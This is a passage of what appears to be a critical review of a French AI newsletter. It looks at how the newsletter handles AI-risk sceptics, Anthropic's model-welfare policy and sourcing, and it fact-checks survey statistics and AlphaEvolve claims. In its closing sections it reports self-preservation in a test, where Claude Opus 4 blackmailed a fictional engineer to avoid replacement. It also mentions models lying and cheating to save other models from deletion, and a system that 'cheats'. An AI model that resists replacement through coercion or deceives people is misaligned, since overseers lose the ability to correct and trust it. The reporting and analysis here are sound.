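LeCun is the sceptic who appears most often in the newsletter. By early December 2025 Jestin was advertising an eight-minute podcast episode on why LeCun considers AGI "un concept bidon" ("a bogus concept"). LeCun's own argument is milder. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that human intelligence is "quite specialized", so calling human-level AI "general" is a misnomer. He prefers "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI. According to heise online's *Meta's head of AI*, he also thinks that people who expect AGI soon are either wrong or using a very personal definition.

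The newsletter partly supports the complaint about definitions. In *Why China will win on humanoid robots*, from about March 2025, Jestin quotes Altman, who calls AGI "a weakly defined term" and means by it a system that can handle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. In the same issue, Hassabis's test is whether a system could invent relativity with only the knowledge Einstein had. These are very different thresholds, and a forecast of AGI is of little use without a stated threshold. When Jestin reported in July 2026 that Hassabis expected AGI within four years or even sooner, he didn't repeat the Einstein test.

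A technology can still be dangerous if its name is a bad one, and LeCun himself expects machines to surpass people. His more important claim is that large language models are a "dead end" because predicting the next word does not produce an understanding of the physical world. He says this in an account of his departure from Meta that Jestin shared in January 2026. If he is right, today's chatbots will not grow into superhuman machines. But in the Paris talk he wanted systems that learn how the world works, plan their actions and pursue an objective. Those abilities are what worry Bengio, so LeCun's criticism of language models is less reassuring than Jestin's podcast title might suggest. LeCun also has a commercial interest now, since his new company is developing such systems.

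Jensen Huang of Nvidia questions Dario Amodei's motives. Jestin wrote in early November 2025 that Huang was "fed up" with Amodei's "attempts at regulatory capture", meaning attempts to shape the rules in his own company's favour. He quotes Huang's unflattering summary of Amodei's position, which is that AI is so frightening, so expensive and so powerful that only Anthropic should build it. Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says*, had reported these remarks on 11 June, almost five months earlier, so Jestin's readers could easily have mistaken an old quarrel for a new one. Nusca (2025), in *Jensen Huang has a bone to pick with Dario Amodei*, gives context that Jestin omits. Huang was answering a question about Amodei's forecast that AI could automate up to half of entry-level office jobs within five years.

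Fortune (2025) had already reported on 1 August that Amodei called Huang's charge that he wanted to control the industry an "outrageous lie" and was angry at people who labelled him a "doomer". He traced his wish to develop beneficial AI quickly to his father's death. Jestin ran Huang's accusation twice that November, the second time beside the news of Nvidia's investment in Anthropic, and did not mention the reply either time. He did contrast the accusation with Huang's new statement that Nvidia had "admired the work of Anthropic and Dario for a long time". Amodei's motives don't determine whether his forecasts are right, and Huang has a financial interest in opposing restrictions on AI because he sells the chips.

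### "Sont-ils perchés ?"

Jestin's sharpest comment on Anthropic is about the welfare of its models. In late November 2025 he reported that the company would not fully retire old versions of Claude and would interview them about their development and preferences before taking them out of service. He put "Sont-ils perchés ?" (roughly, "Are they out of their minds?") before the headline.

The passages Jestin quotes contain two reasons for the policy. One is that a model might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. The other is that, in tests, some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. A company could want to prevent this even if it were certain that its models felt nothing. Jestin's joke targets both reasons but only really fits the first, and Anthropic's staff are cautious about that one, writing that models "might" have morally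 relevant preferences.

Jestin made the same joke in January 2026 about the new constitution for Claude, a document that sets out how Anthropic wants the model to think and behave. He quoted a sentence about Claude's "psychological security, sense of self, and wellbeing" in order "to give a taste". By July his tone had changed, and he asked whether large language models are capable of emotions. He quoted Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the inner workings of its models. Olah said his team had found internal states that functionally imitate joy, fear and grief.

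This time Jestin added no joke. The answer to his question depends on the word "functionally", which he didn't explain. A state can influence a model's behaviour the way fear influences a person's without the model feeling anything.

### What Jestin says himself

Jestin expresses his own worries mostly in asides, usually about what people will do with AI. In November 2022 he called footage of a Chinese drone ordering residents to go for a Covid test "flippant" (French for "creepy"). In March 2025, after describing software that tracks factory workers and a demonstration in which a boss berates "Number 17", he wrote that if this was what AI was for, he couldn't wait for robots to take over the work. That November he told readers to watch out for a security flaw that lets one hacked humanoid robot infect others nearby. In April 2026, below a video of a Chinese light show with more than 22,000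 drones, he asked readers to imagine the drones with explosives and an AI good enough to find targets. His longest comment on any AI risk is still the one from April 2023 about jobs.

He is less direct about extinction. Calling the three points of 2025 "reminders" suggests that he thinks the danger is too well established to need defending, and he chose to make a podcast episode about it. But when he shared a short film about an AI-triggered nuclear war in December 2023, his only comment was that LeCun "would find it ridiculous". In the known issues of the newsletter, he doesn't say how likely he thinks a catastrophe is or whether he would have signed the letter. He takes existential risk seriously enough to keep bringing it up, but what he has written doesn't place him in any of his four camps.

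### The long pieces behind the padlock

In 2026 Jestin reserved his summaries of the main documents on AI risk for paying subscribers. In January these included pieces on Claude's constitution and on Amodei's thirty-page essay about the risks of powerful AI. In April, subscribers could read why human control over AI weapons is "an illusion" and how models lie and cheat to save other models from deletion. The July pieces included one on Anthropic's call for a global pause in AI development and its warning about self-improving AI, and another on the company's two scenarios for 2028.

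Non-subscribers could still see that Anthropic had called for a pause, but not what it wanted to stop, for how long or on what conditions. The paywall also affects how they see Anthropic, because four of these six pieces summarise the company's own documents or an essay by its chief executive, while Huang's accusation and "Sont-ils perchés ?" were free.

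## How does it summarise English-language sources, and how accurately?

Most items in Parlons Futur consist largely of English sentences that Jestin pastes from the source article. He cuts a lot, rewrites little, and occasionally adds a gloss or comment in French.

In the July 2026 issue, 24 of Jestin's 33 items are entirely in English, seven are in French, and two mix the languages. A reader without English could follow the items on the charred papyrus, SoftBank's data centres, a feature film made with AI, the emotions of language models, a welding robot, Charlemagne's descendants and a prehistoric population crash. They would miss the comparison of Chinese and American AI prices, Hassabis's forecast of AGI and all five items from *The Economist*. Jestin may not have translated all the French items himself. He credits Futur Proche, a French source, with sharing Chris Olah's remarks on what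 his team found inside its models.

The newsletter therefore helps its readers more by saving them time than by sparing them from reading English. The table shows how often Jestin credits some of his main sources in the free part of three issues.

| Outlet | May 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| *The New York Times* | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| *The Wall Street Journal* | 0 | 3 | 0 |
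| *MIT Technology Review* | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| *Financial Times* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| JDN (*Journal du Net*) | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| TTSO | 1 | 1 | 0 |

JDN is a business and technology site for which Jestin has written columns. TTSO is a French newsletter that summarises the news, so an item he credits to "Figaro via TTSO" is a summary of a summary. The totals understate his reliance on the press, because in May 2025 he labelled more than a dozen links only "source", and readers have to click to see whose reporting it is. In December he put a dollar sign after several outlets' names, apparently to warn of a paywall. Readers who don't subscribe to those outlets can't easily check his summaries against the original articles.

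### Whose opinion is it?

In the older issues, readers could often tell from the language who was speaking. In a November 2022 item on using GPT-3 instead of Google, Jestin wrote the headline and the warning in French and left a user's testimonial in English, in quotation marks. A few months later he labelled his long reply to Yann LeCun "Mon commentaire". He now also comments in English, often without a label. In July 2026, he summarised the advice of Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, that businesses should run AI models on their own data, then added that the advice was "obviously self-serving" but contained "more than a grain of truth". The judgement may be Jestin's or that of someone he was reading.

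The hardest case is in *Tout brûler jusqu'à la Manche*, the December 2025 issue. Under a headline about a sudden decline in the use of AI at work, which he credits to *The Economist*, Jestin gives a figure from a US Census Bureau survey that had fallen from 12 to 11 percent in two weeks. The next line is "However, the methodology means this data has zero value." The detailed criticism that follows is that the Census Bureau's examples of AI include machine learning and voice recognition, so people might count systems that are twenty years old, but the question covers only AI used in "producing goods and services", so it leaves out marketing and fraud prevention. The item then goes back to reporting, with a Stanford economist's finding that use at work fell from 46 percent in June to 37 percent in September.

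Jestin gives the criticism no author, quotation marks or label, so it could be his own, *The Economist*'s or an analyst's. This matters because the criticism dismisses the first piece of evidence for the headline above it. The criticism also goes too far, since a badly worded question can still reveal a trend if the bureau asks it the same way each time, though a change of one point in two weeks may be noise.

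Readers also can't tell whether Jestin did some of the calculations himself or copied them. In May 2025, for example, he reported that the driverless taxi company Waymo gave more rides in San Francisco with 300 cars than Lyft did with 45,000 drivers, and that each Waymo car therefore did the work of more than 150 people. The division is correct, but the comparison is poor if many of those drivers work only a few hours a week.

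He was much clearer about a solar-powered motorcycle in the December issue. He introduced his calculation as "my quick check" and listed his assumptions, so readers can change them and redo the sum. He assumed a 10,000 watt-hour battery, one square metre of panels (judged from a photograph) producing 200 watts, and ten hours of charging a day. The panels would then supply 2,000 watt-hours a day and fill the battery in five days. He called the 200 watts generous, and ten hours a day at full output is even more generous, so a real motorcycle would take longer.

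### Half of AI researchers and the risk of extinction

This section checks four claims from Jestin's summaries against their original sources. All four are prominent claims about AI with an identifiable origin. They are not a random sample of the hundreds of items he has published, so they can't be used to estimate his error rate.

The first is a survey result he has used twice to show that AI researchers take extinction seriously. In April 2023 Jestin wrote that "over 700 top academics and researchers" behind the leading AI companies had answered a survey the year before, and that half of them saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from AI. He did not name the survey or say where he had read about it. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) had used the same wording a few weeks earlier in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*,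 an essay for *The New York Times*.

The original is the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI. The group wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at either of two major machine-learning conferences, whether or not they worked at a leading company. It received 738 responses, some of them incomplete, for a response rate of 17 percent.

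Far fewer than 700 people answered the question behind the claim. AI Impacts asked 149 respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause extinction or similar disempowerment. Their median answer was 5 percent, so at least half of them answered 5 percent or less. It asked another 162 how likely the same outcome was as a result of people being unable to control AI. Their median was 10 percent, which matches the claim's "half". As AI Impacts pointed out, the second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The difference could be due to chance, since the two groups contained different people, or to a common error of judgement in which a more detailed story seems more probable.

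All respondents were also meant to answer a broader question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2022, 48 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with extinction given as the example, and 25 percent gave it no chance. "Half" is a fair approximation of this result too, but the answers could also cover extremely bad outcomes other than extinction.

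The result still has some value despite the small groups, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, according to its *FAQ*, so each group should resemble the whole. With 162 people, though, sampling error alone could move a result near 50 percent by about eight points in either direction. A larger survey in October 2023 drew 2,778 responses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the results for four versions of the question.

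| Outcome | Respondents in 2023 | Gave it at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 47% |
| The same, because people cannot control AI | 661 | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 41% |

An accurate short version would be "between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question". "Half" is at the top of that range. Worried researchers may have been more willing to reply, but AI Impacts found the same median of 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject.

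When Jestin repeated the claim in May 2025, he shortened it to half of surveyed researchers seeing "double-digit odds of extinction". He gave no year and linked only to a "source". This version leaves out disempowerment, a serious omission because the respondents' figures also covered people surviving but permanently losing control of their fate. The flaws in the 2023 version came from the *Times* essay, whereas this omission was introduced when the claim was shortened, either by Jestin or in the source he linked to.

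### The 36 percent and Stanford

In the April 2023 issue, Jestin also wrote that 36 percent of researchers believed AI could cause a "nuclear-level catastrophe". He attributed this to a survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), but Stanford had not conducted one. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) is an annual compendium of data, much of it from other organisations.

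The number comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Its results cover 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 percent of everyone who met that condition. The United States was overrepresented, with 58 percent of respondents but only 35 percent of the members of the field's main association.

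Michael and colleagues asked a sample of language specialists whether it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of those who took a side, 36 percent agreed, some only weakly, and 64 percent disagreed. Jestin's "could" is a reasonable substitute for "plausible", but his "researchers" is too broad for this sample, and he left out the date. The survey took place in May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT, but readers saw the figure during the argument over GPT-4 and could easily have taken it for a reaction to that model.

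Michael and colleagues concluded, however, that 36 percent understates how many researchers are seriously concerned about harm from AI. Some respondents objected that nuclear war was too extreme a comparison and said they would have agreed with a milder statement.

Jestin almost certainly took the item from Futurism, a technology news site that had also credited Stanford with the survey. His sentences closely match its article, and he kept the words "for example" in a sentence about AGI after cutting the sentence it illustrated. Other journalists described the survey's origin correctly. Fox News reported that Stanford was highlighting a study by researchers from three universities.

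Jestin inherited the wrong attribution from Futurism, but he removed a caveat himself. Futurism had specified that the 36 percent referred only to decisions made by AI, not to people misusing it. The site had also written that "only" 57 percent of researchers thought recent progress was leading towards AGI. Jestin improved on this by dropping the "only", which had made a majority sound small. Neither version mentions that the survey team deliberately left AGI undefined and told respondents to use the definition they preferred, which weakens the 57 percent figure.

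### Forty-eight multiplications

In May 2025 Jestin wrote that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, had made mathematical discoveries that "NO human has". For example, he wrote that it had reduced the number of operations needed to multiply two 4x4 matrices (square grids of numbers) from 49 to 48, the first advance in 56 years.

The 49 and 48 are numbers of multiplications, not of total operations. Both methods also need many additions, which mathematicians leave out of the count because multiplying large matrices takes far more computation than adding them. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications for 4x4 matrices. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2x2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4x4 matrix can be treated as a 2x2 matrix whose entries are themselves 2x2 matrices, so using his method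 at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

Saving one multiplication matters more for large matrices because the saving compounds. A computer can divide a large matrix into a 4x4 grid of blocks, divide each block in the same way and continue down to single numbers. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes six rounds and reduces the total number of multiplications by about 12 percent, since (48/49)⁶ is about 0.88.

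In its paper, Google DeepMind claims the improvement for matrices of complex numbers, which have a real and an "imaginary" part, and calls it the first advance on Strassen's method in that setting. One complex multiplication takes several ordinary ones, so the new procedure doesn't automatically save work on ordinary numbers. "First advance in 56 years" is also wrong without the words "complex numbers", because in 2022 an earlier DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, had already got down to 47 multiplications in a restricted arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1.

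Jestin's link is again marked only "source", so the distinction may have been lost before the claim reached him, but "multiplications" would have fitted in the bullet point as easily as "operations". Jestin was more careful in the rest of the item than in its headline. Using *MIT Technology Review*, he explained that AlphaEvolve works on problems that can be written as code and whose solutions a computer can evaluate. He also reported that in tests on more than 50 mathematical puzzles, it matched the best existing solution in 75 percent of cases and beat it in 20 percent. That December, he shared a *New Scientist* article with the further caution that AlphaEvolve occasionally "cheats" to find a solution.

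### The blackmail test

Jestin summarised the story about Claude Opus 4's blackmail attempts better than the other three, at least in the body of the email. He credited TechCrunch and reported that the model often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair when it learned that another system would replace it. He then qualified this by adding that Anthropic had designed the scenario to make blackmail the last resort.

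Jestin writes the subject lines himself, and he was less careful with this one. He wrote "AI tries to blackmail engineer" without mentioning that this was a test or that the engineer was fictional. Some subscribers read only the subject line, so they would have missed the caveat.

Anthropic's system card, the safety report it published with the model, supports the caveat. It also says that the model's only alternative to blackmail was to accept being replaced, and that the model generally strongly preferred to argue for its survival by legitimate means, such as appealing to the people in charge. Jestin's summary omits that preference. The TechCrunch statement he quotes, that the model "frequently" tried blackmail, is accurate for the test but doesn't show what the model does in ordinary use.

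In July 2026 Jestin returned to the story with an Ars Technica article in which Anthropic attributed the blackmail to internet texts about evil machines. According to the headline, the company "blames" dystopian science fiction, but in the passage he quoted, it only "thinks" such texts were "primarily" the cause. He kept both qualifications and a reminder that the blackmail had happened in a "theoretical testing scenario". He didn't include any of Anthropic's evidence, so his readers can't judge whether the company had tested this explanation or merely found it plausible.
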